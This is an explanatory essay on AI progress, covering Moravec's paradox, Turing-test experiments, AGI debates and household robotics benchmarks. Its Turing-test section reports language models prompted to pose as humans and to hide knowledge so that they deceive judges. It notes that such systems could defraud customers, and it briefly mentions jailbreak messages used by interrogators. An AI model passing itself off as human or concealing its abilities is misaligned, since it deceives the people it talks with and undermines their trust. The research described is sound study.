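Erdil expected AI to partly or fully automate four kinds of work relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. He distinguished jobs by their need for complex perception or dexterity, which he thought was small for teachers and pharmacists even though they work in person.

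Mathematics and software have gone as he predicted. By December 2025, language models could solve problems at the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. For software, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes on half its attempts, where length means how long a human professional needs. METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The measure can overstate the models' ability because METR compares them with someone new to the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an experienced employee's daily work.

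Progress on manual work has been slower. Posa (2025) writes in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots can't match a toddler's dexterity and are falling further behind AI without a body. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes how the company's robots attempted chores such as turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. They succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average. That is far from reliable, but it surprised Benjie Holson, the roboticist who had chosen the chores because he thought existing robots couldn't do them. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do.

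The predicted order has been right so far, but it was easy to predict in December 2024, when chatbots were already writing programs and robots were struggling with laundry. Someone who had never thought about evolution could have predicted the same order from the abundance of text and the ease of checking mathematics and code automatically. Physical Intelligence treats the paradox mainly as a shortage of data. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an evolutionarily old skill for which machines have plenty of data.

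### An old skill that machines learned early

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan points out that people once used vision to illustrate the paradox and no longer do. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, suddenly made programs much better at recognising objects. Chatbots became fluent about a decade later. Recognising objects is far older than language and animals' lives have always depended on it, so if evolutionary age alone determined how hard a skill is for machines, they should have learned to recognise objects after they became fluent.

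Erdil's full rule is consistent with this, because it allows data to make up for worse methods and there were plenty of photographs to learn from. But the rule then relies heavily on data. If enough data can let machines acquire an old skill decades earlier, a forecaster needs to know how quickly engineers can collect data on physical action, which can't be inferred from the skill's age.

The case gives more support to Moravec's faith in faster computers. According to Narayanan, researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning before *Mind Children* came out. They lacked the computing power until they began to use graphics chips, which can do a great many calculations at once, for AI shortly before the breakthrough. But Moravec did not foresee that neural networks would be the method. In 1991 he listed them among the well-publicised fads that produce "simple showcase demonstrations"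 and then get stuck on real problems.

Some basic visual tasks remained hard for machines after the breakthrough. *BabyVision* (2026) tested models that do well on doctoral-level questions and found that they struggled with visual puzzles that small children solve easily, such as finding the piece that fits a gap. It attributes this to the models turning shapes into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact curve of an edge. *KidVis* (2026) found a similar gap on ten kinds of child-level visual task, and making the models larger didn't reliably help. These results show that vision involves several skills, and that machines can recognise a cat long before they can match two jagged outlines. Both papers appeared in January 2026, and newer models may do better.

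### A hundred tasks

In its broad form, the paradox claims that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested this claim on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, because they are dull, or tasks that are hopeless for both, because there is no progress to report. They mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

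Imagine 100 tasks spread evenly over the four possibilities. The examples are Narayanan's:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25, such as judging how bright an image is | 25, such as playing football |
| Hard for people | 25, such as searching the web | 25, such as predicting share prices |

Call the four numbers *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

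r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With 25 tasks in every cell, *ad* and *bc* are equal and the correlation is zero, so you can't use a task's difficulty for people to predict its difficulty for machines. If we leave out the tasks that are easy for both and the tasks that are hard for both, *a* and *d* become zero. The correlation is then −625/625, or −1, which looks like a perfect paradox but results entirely from leaving those tasks out.

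The same thing happens even if mostly the same tasks are hard for people and machines. If 40 tasks are easy for both, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for machines, the true correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is +0.6. Dropping the 80 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both still gives a correlation of −1.

Researchers deliberately make a similar selection when they design many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a set of visual reasoning puzzles for AI, tested its puzzles on people to make sure that all of them were solvable. This is a sensible way to find out what machines still lack, but a test built from tasks that people can do and machines can't tells us little about how common such tasks are.

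There is now some evidence against the broad claim from tasks that researchers didn't select in this way. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard people and three models found individual puzzles in five families, including mazes, sudoku and minesweeper. The average correlation between people and a model was between 0.59 and 0.72, about the same as between one model and another. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long tasks on a computer, found that 76 per cent of the tasks people rated hard were also hard for AI agents, compared with 44 per cent of the tasks people rated easy.

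These results do not refute Moravec's original comparison, because each compares tasks of the same kind. A hard maze can be harder than an easy one for both people and machines, even if machines find every maze easier than folding a shirt. *OSWorld 2.0* provides weak evidence for Moravec's comparison, since many tasks that people found easy were hard for agents because they required perception and interaction. *CogToM* (2026), a test of whether models understand what other people know and feel, found the same pattern. On most kinds of question, models did about as well as the level of agreement between human experts would suggest. But on questions about what someone can perceive, the experts always agreed, while the models averaged below 30 per cent.

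The problem of choosing tasks is also smaller for these two competences than Narayanan's argument suggests. Predicting share prices is irrelevant because neither competence requires it. Both consist of things that ordinary or capable adults already do, so a fair test could draw one sample from what people do with words and another from what they do with their hands.

### Reasoning with and without fixed rules

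Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks by applying fixed rules to symbols. Such programs work in closed domains, such as chess, where the rules cover everything that can happen. They fail in open-ended work, such as law, as soon as something unexpected matters. Narayanan adds that reasoning may not be a separate skill, since human reasoning constantly uses abilities that animal brains developed much earlier.

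He wrote, in February 2026 at the latest, that AI still couldn't replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. Such judgements date quickly, but his reasons may last longer. One is that these fields have no automatic marking, and another is that a machine can't reason its way to medical facts that nobody has discovered. Neither obstacle is related to evolution, so Erdil's argument gives no reason to expect them to disappear.

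These obstacles may delay full language competence, but they won't make capable robots arrive sooner. A household robot also works in an open domain, where it may encounter hazards such as wet floors or people it doesn't know, such as visiting children, and it has to solve the physical problems too.

### From an order to a number of years

Moravec's comparison and Erdil's rule therefore give a fairly good reason to expect language competence before embodied competence, but very little indication of how long the gap will be. Erdil's own attempt at a date doesn't help, because even if one accepts every step, it gives a single estimate for everything a brain does, with no separate figures for language and physical skill. For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, he reasons from how much computing it might take to discover learning methods as good as the brain's. He assumes the answer lies between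 what researchers had used by 2025, which he puts at 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and 10<sup>45</sup>, an upper limit for the whole of evolution, with every power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 to 19 powers of ten, a chance of 16 to 20 per cent. Erdil rounds this to 20, halves it to allow for errors in the model, and then argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher than the resulting 10 per cent.

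Measured rates of progress are more useful, but there are few for physical skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing about as fast. A 64-fold shortfall is six doublings, which would take two years if the horizon doubled every four months. That is roughly the lag METR found. The time horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, closing the same shortfall would take ten years.

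METR warned that its figures for computer use were very uncertain, and it had no figures for housework. Poor visual perception also can't fully explain the lag, because models did about as badly on a test that gave them web pages as text. So it is unclear whether a robot learning to cook will improve at the rate seen in computer use or the rate seen in self-driving.

Either pace could also change. Someone who extended the trend in object recognition from 2011 would have missed the breakthrough of 2012, and Narayanan thinks robotics could have one just as suddenly. He calls it false comfort to assume that manual jobs are safe because robotics is hard. Holson, who knew the field well, designed its hardest tests, and robots completed nearly all of them within three months.

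## What the language tests have shown

Turing's test for conversation went unpassed for about 75 years, compared with three months for Holson's robot tests. In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two language models had passed it. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a test with a longer time limit.

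Most earlier experiments used an easier format, in which a judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports one such experiment. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes. Players whose partner was a bot recognised it 60 per cent of the time.

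In Turing's version of the test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once, and knows that exactly one of them is a machine. This is harder for the machine than a test with only one witness, because the judge can compare it directly with a person instead of with a general idea of how people talk. In earlier three-party tests, judges identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

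### Five minutes and two strangers

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, wrote the first message in each, and had five minutes in total. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters. The program delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that its speed would not give it away. At the end, the interrogator chose which witness was human, rated their confidence in the choice, and gave a reason.

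Before each conversation, the language model received one of two sets of written instructions, called prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included some recent news and the instructions that human players received. The persona prompt added instructions to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after testing five prompts on seven models.

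The analysis covered 1,023 games. The *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so guessing would produce a rate of 50 per cent.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
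| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The test included ELIZA to check that the judges were trying. If they had picked at random, they would have chosen ELIZA as the human half the time, as they would any other program, but they chose it less often. Some who did choose it thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be AI.

With the persona, Llama did about as well as the people it competed against. GPT-4.5 did significantly better than its human competitors, which is odd for a test of whether judges can tell people from machines. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of what a human and an AI are like, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does.

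Turing forecast that by the end of the twentieth century interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 30 per cent for the machine. GPT-4.5 and Llama met that figure overall even with the basic prompt, but GPT-4o did not. As *Who are you?* points out, though, the figure was a prediction about progress, not a pass mark. The organisers of a 2014 contest in London confused the two when they declared that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after fooling a third of the judges.

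### What gave the machines away, and what didn't

Turing imagined an interrogator who asked about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Jones and Bergen's interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. In 61 per cent they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about style (27 per cent) and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), and many said they could "just tell".

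The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Few people did either, and the tricks may have worked, or shrewder people may have happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love and feeling the wind, so even if they lack bodily understanding, a casual question about bodies can't be expected to reveal it.

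In the Turing test, not knowing something was one of the better signs that a participant was human. A modern model can answer far more questions than any ordinary person, so its answers have to leave out most of that knowledge for it to pass as human. In 1950 a machine seemed most likely to be given away by its lack of intelligence, but now too much knowledge can expose it. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

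### Is the persona a cheat?

BGR's June 2026 news report *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* discounts the result because the persona may have steered the model towards a conversational style, which is different from general intelligence. GPT-4.5's win rate was about half as high without the persona, which gives this objection some support.

Jones and Bergen reply that every machine, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They also argue that slang and typing errors can't be enough to reach 50 per cent, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with, and those people can use slang too.

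This reply is good but incomplete, because nobody coached the people. Jones and Bergen admit that the human witnesses might have matched the model if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. The persona also included information about what sort of person a judge finds convincing, which the model had apparently not worked out for itself. Bergen likewise told the university that he doubted the models' ability to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

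Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it to write the prompt for its own part. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible giveaway. They expected the model to fail because there is much less Finnish than English to learn from, everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language, and in earlier research even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

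The model passed. In May 2026, 36 judges completed the test, and each was free to give an uncertain answer, which counted as undecided. Segersven and Henttonen scored them with

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 is chance. The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, so IR = 1/36, or about 0.03. Judges who went by language did worse than chance, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models worked better, though with so few of them this could be luck.

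So a newer model could write its own part, even in a language where it should have been at a disadvantage. But 36 verdicts are too few to show that the judges were guessing. The margin of error runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end the judges would have been right about twice as often as they were wrong.

### More time, better judges, something to lose

Five minutes isn't long. The typical conversation in the original experiment had eight messages, about four from each side. Suppose a machine makes a revealing mistake in one message out of a hundred. Over four messages the chance of at least one mistake is

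1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup> ≈ 4%

Suppose a machine has a 1 per cent chance of showing a fault in each message it sends. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test, the typical conversation had 22 messages, half of them from the witness, so the chance of at least one fault would be about 10 per cent. In a two-hour interview at the same pace, the witness would send 88 messages, and the chance would be 59 per cent. Some faults, such as contradicting something said an hour earlier, can't appear in a short test.

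The extra ten minutes made little difference. Jones and Bergen ran 396 games with 205 new Prolific participants and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. Llama had won 65 per cent of its five-minute games against Prolific judges, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, though a drop of that size could be chance.

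The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but they were a less strict test than their length suggests. Each participant was judge and witness at the same time, and judges asked an average of only five questions. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which participants tried to pick the real group discussion over a generated one, also found no significant benefit from longer conversations. Participants were right 61 per cent of the time, and their accuracy was close to chance when the threads reached 16 posts, perhaps because they lost concentration. More text helps only if the judge knows what to look for and keeps paying attention.

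Many people who use chatbots don't seem to know how to recognize one. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of them predicted who would identify the model correctly. The students did better than the Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask one another about campus lunch spots. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Experts on AI would have other ways to catch a model, and Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting them, along with psychologists, to find out whether anyone can do it reliably. Their own participants got no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes.

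Weak incentives may have affected both the judges and the human witnesses. The students took part for course credit and the Finns for a chance at one of four €50 gift cards, so judges may have preferred a pleasant chat to an interrogation. The witnesses may not have tried very hard either. That would directly help the machine in a three-party test, where a judge might choose a convincing machine over a bored person who types "idk lol". Jones and Bergen propose offering rewards to see whether judges become more discriminating.

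These reasons make it plausible that a long test with expert, well-paid judges would catch today's models, but only running the test would show whether it does.

Tests of spoken conversation have given a different result. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a preliminary Turing test for systems that listen and reply in speech, human judges classified dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time. Speech carries pauses, interruptions and tone, which text does not show. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, used 1,916 human judges and included tasks other than conversation, such as captioning pictures, associating words and detecting objects. Their title describes the gap between people and AI as narrowing, not closed.

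### A bet that someone still has to settle

The best-known strict version of the Turing test comes from a bet. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no machine would pass by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stake is $20,000. The winner chooses a charity to receive the money, and the non-profit Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

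Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat on a committee of three, or appoint someone, and those two members choose a neutral third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

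- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the foils.

The ranking makes the test stricter than it looks. Imagine a computer so good that the judges can only guess, and suppose that each judge labels one of the four candidates as the machine. The chance that a given judge spares the computer is 3/4, so its chance of convincing at least two of them is

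3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 27/32 ≈ 84%

If the computer imitates a human perfectly, all four candidates are equally likely to rank first. At least two candidates always meet the condition, and ties can raise that number, so the computer's chance is at least one in two but well short of certain. It could therefore fail a single trial by bad luck. However, a session has at least three trials, the general rules don't set how many the computer must pass, and Kurzweil may call extra sessions before the final one in 2029 if he pays for them.

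The rules give the sceptic a say in choosing the judges, which should make it harder for him to reject the outcome, but they don't require expert judges or reward anyone for a correct verdict. Kurzweil himself has been fairly strict. He found Eugene Goostman lacking in 2014, did not claim victory, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

By the end of 2026 no result had settled the bet. Jones and Bergen's experiments can't settle it, because their longest conversations lasted 15 minutes. Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. In late October 2025 they put the chance at 85 per cent on the Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

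A strict test can disappear before any program passes it, as the Loebner Prize did. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, set up this yearly Turing-test contest in 1990. The most humanlike program each year won a bronze medal. The silver was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, and nobody had won it by the time the contest last ran in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* attracted only five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous". Metaculus gave no reason on the question's page, though a defunct contest can't award a medal.

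The medal still matters to forecasters because a Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI requires a system to pass an equivalent test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers this the hardest of the question's four conditions because it is the only one in which people are trying to make the machine fail.

### "We have artificial systems that are generally intelligent"

Some academics think the question is already settled. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at UC San Diego. The linguist, Leon Bergen, is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test study.

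The opening reposted in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) begins with Turing and the question of whether machines could show flexible, general competence such that they could pass as human "to unaware humans". It then turns to a result from March 2025, the month of Jones and Bergen's first report. It adds that current systems do many of the clever things people do and aren't confined to one kind of problem. This breadth is the more important part of the case, because a chatbot that only knew how to pass for a 19-year-old would also fool unaware humans.

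Chen and colleagues reject two familiar arguments against calling language models intelligent. One is that the models have no bodies. The other is that they have no agency, meaning that they don't set goals of their own or act unless someone asks. Chen and colleagues agree with Ma and Narayanan about bodies, and the example of the paralysed writer supports their view.

Agency is harder to set aside when judging competence than when judging intelligence. Intelligence may not require initiative, since an adviser who speaks only when consulted may still be brilliant. But language competence includes knowledge work, and much of that does require initiative. For example, a lawyer who never mentions an approaching deadline because the client didn't ask is doing the job badly.

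Critics can also object to judging people and models alike by what they produce, as Chen and colleagues do. Engineers trained the models on human writing, so we would expect humanlike output whether or not anything humanlike produced it. This objection has some force when the evidence is friendly chat, because there is so much of it to imitate, but much less when the evidence is a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

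*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written in reply, objects that Chen and colleagues start by discussing general intelligence and then slip into discussing AGI. A system can have general intelligence in the ordinary sense if it copes with many kinds of problem, even if it handles some of them badly, as most people do. Evidence of breadth can establish this, but the system may still fall short of AGI under a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, where poor long-term memory alone is enough to fail.

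### Two scores for the same model

In September 2026 the same dispute arose over a single model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do and what its goal is. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent.

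On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two results for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods of context management. Context management determines what information a model keeps, summarises or drops during a long task. If it is done poorly, the model may lose what it learned ten moves earlier and have to learn it again.

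Which score is right depends on what one wants to know. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models, since otherwise a company could gain points through its software rather than its model. A customer who buys the model and the software together may care more about the higher figure. Using the company's software is legitimate in practice, but scores obtained with it aren't comparable with those from the standard harness.

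OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the test and published the near-perfect score, said that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. This is sensible, because each environment, though unfamiliar, is a small world with fixed rules and a definite goal. A system can master all of them without being able to advise a client whose problem nobody has defined. The benchmark also has very little to do with conversation, so the score adds evidence of learning ability to the case for general AI but has no bearing on the Turing test.

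Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that month. He signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which suggests he would want much more than a puzzle score, since that covers only a small part of the definition's ten abilities. Under a bet that Marcus describes on his blog, a panel acceptable to both sides will decide whether AI can do a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2027, with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each. The panel may take months to decide and may also comment on how general the successful systems are. The bet is closer to an unambiguous milestone than most benchmarks are, because a leading sceptic accepted the conditions beforehand.

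### Passed, but not settled

The three-party Turing test meets Newman's criteria for a milestone better than critics often allow. Jones and Bergen fixed their hypotheses in advance, ran the test on separate groups of people, and used ELIZA to show that their judges could identify a weak machine. The result also has practical consequences, since a system that can pass for a human stranger can answer a company's customers or defraud them. The test does worse on directness, because its own designers say it measures humanlikeness, and a model can raise its score by hiding knowledge that employers would value.

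Passing it therefore hasn't persuaded the sceptics, and a better chatbot won't either, because they object to the test itself. In the speech test, however, judges could usually tell the machines from the people, so the systems lacked something that a later system may have. The two-hour interviews of the Kurzweil and Kapor bet haven't been held, so current models might fail them badly or might have been able to pass for a year already.

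So March 2025 is a defensible date for the first clear demonstration of humanlike conversation in short text exchanges. Language competence also includes reasoning and knowledge work. Models have strong results in mathematics and software, but nobody has combined conversation, reasoning and ordinary professional work in one test that sceptics agreed to in advance. Kurzweil's bet is still the closest thing to such a test that has a deadline, and he could call a session at any time before the end of 2029 if he were willing to pay for it.

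## What robots can do and what holds them back

Kurzweil's candidate only has to type, but a robot in a kitchen has to turn what it sees into arm movements. Engineers now usually do this with a vision-language-action model, which is built on a language model. The approach started with RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in a 2023 paper as a way to "transfer web knowledge to robotic control". The company's later Gemini Robotics models use the same idea.

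### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent example from Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion adjustable values. Some four billion belong to a network that began as Gemma3, an open Google model already trained on text and images. A smaller network of 860 million, the "action expert", produces the movements. The robot repeats these steps:

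1. Its cameras take pictures, and gauges in its joints measure its position. The network turns patches of each picture into embeddings, as a language model does with words.
2. The instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", enters as text. A companion network chooses the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and an image generator draws what the cameras should see once the step has gone well.
3. The large network combines the pictures, the text and the drawing.
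4. The action expert reads the large network's internal numbers and produces a *chunk*, a short series of movements.
5. The robot carries out the chunk, or only the beginning of it, and looks again.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a two-armed robot on wheels. Each chunk in that system contains 630 numbers, because it has 30 movements of 21 numbers each: three for the base, two for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.

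The network learns mostly from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. If it simply learned the average of what they did, it would sometimes do something that none of them did. Suppose half the operators reach round a vase on the left and half on the right. The average movement goes through the vase. Many systems avoid this with *flow matching*. During training, engineers mix a recorded chunk *a* with random noise *ε*:

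x = tε + (1 − t)a

where t lies between 0 and 1. The network sees x and learns to predict ε − a, the difference between the noise and the recording. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise (t = 1) and removes the predicted difference in a few small steps until t reaches 0. If a joint should turn to 10 degrees and the noise happens to be 4, the difference is −6, and 4 − (−6) gives 10. Different random starts can lead to the left or the right of the vase, so the network doesn't have to settle on the middle.

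It is harder to tell how much of this comes from language training. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) credits knowledge from the internet with letting models such as RT-2 recognise and handle household objects without training for each task. Physical Intelligence reports that 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first training phase of an earlier model, π0.5, did not come from mobile robots doing housework. But many came from other kinds of robot, so the figure doesn't show what the text contributed.

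Larchenko and colleagues' network reads no text. They replaced each task's written instruction with a learned code and deleted all but 256 of the 257,152 entries in the vocabulary the network had inherited. The network still did a fair number of chores, although it had not kept the ability to follow written instructions from its earlier training.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

For *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence took robots to three real homes that were not in the training data and had them put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. The robots succeeded consistently. This was an advance on robots that worked only in their makers' laboratories, though all three chores require little precision, since a sock can land anywhere in the basket.

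π0.7 attempted harder things. It folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data, and succeeded 80 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the job on the same arms by remote control. Those operators could surely fold a T-shirt with their own hands nearly every time. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in the arms and grippers, or in working without a sense of touch, and a better network alone would not remove it.

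The model had more trouble with an air fryer, succeeding 5 per cent of the time without guidance and 95 per cent with a person guiding it, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). Coaching like this falls between remote operation and autonomy, because the robot makes its own movements while a person decides what it should do next. Physical Intelligence can train the companion network on the coaching sessions and then run the robot without the person. But in April 2026 the model still couldn't make toast from a single command.

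It is also unclear how new the air fryer was to the model. Physical Intelligence found two training episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some material from an open dataset. The Decoder watched that material and saw a robot arm open an air-fryer drawer and put a bottle inside, which is very close to putting in a sweet potato. Physical Intelligence considers the episodes quite different, but concedes that with so much data nobody can be certain which tasks are new.

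The most relevant result for physical skill comes from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. In September 2026 it reported that it had tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The robots finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent when they used a version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

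Figure chose the tasks and scored the trials itself, so the result needs independent confirmation. Even so, a success rate over 30 homes is far more informative than a film such as Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, which shows a single success. In the film, two humanoids hang up clothes, take out the trash and make a bed together in under two minutes. Figure says each robot acted from its own cameras, with no central coordinator.

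Customers can't yet buy a robot model that does an unfamiliar job without preparation. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), who upload their own data and train the model further for their own application. The company claims its models greatly reduce the data and effort this takes.

### Tests with outside judges

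The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest in which programs control a simulated robot in simulated homes without human help. The organisers score the leading entries on room arrangements that the entrants haven't seen. The 2025 contest had 50 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) reports that the tasks took 6.6 minutes on average and that the longest took about 14. For the 2026 contest, the organisers supplied training data from 20,000 demonstrations, totalling 1,950 hours, which people had recorded by operating the simulated robot (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026).

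The winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge in 2025 completed 12.4 per cent of its attempts. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the second-placed team in 2026, reports that the 2026 winner completed 48.2 per cent. That team, The North Star, had come fourth a year earlier with 7.6 per cent, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025).

For the second contest, the organisers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times. If the new tasks were easier, the improvement would look larger than it was. He and colleagues tested their system separately on the 50 old tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. It completed 38.1 per cent of the public versions, against 11.2 per cent for the 2025 winner, despite the tighter time limit. The new tasks were a little easier for their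 system, at 43.8 per cent, but most of the improvement was real.

The contest ranks entries by a *Q-score*, which gives partial credit for the share of a task's goals that a robot has met. The 2026 winner's Q-score was 0.683, well above its rate of complete success, because robots often do most of a chore and then fail. Long chores punish small mistakes. If a chore has ten steps and a robot gets each one right 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it finishes

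0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 48%

of its attempts. To finish 99 per cent it would need to get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time. In Larchenko and colleagues' experience, a single failed grasp ends many attempts, and the human demonstrations contain almost no examples of recovering from one.

Success also varies greatly from task to task. The model by Larchenko and colleagues had a Q-score of at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight. Robots struggle with planning as well as dexterity. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested how well systems plan long household tasks. The best systems met 59 per cent of the goals but completed only 16 per cent of the tasks. Those systems used GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, and newer models may plan better.

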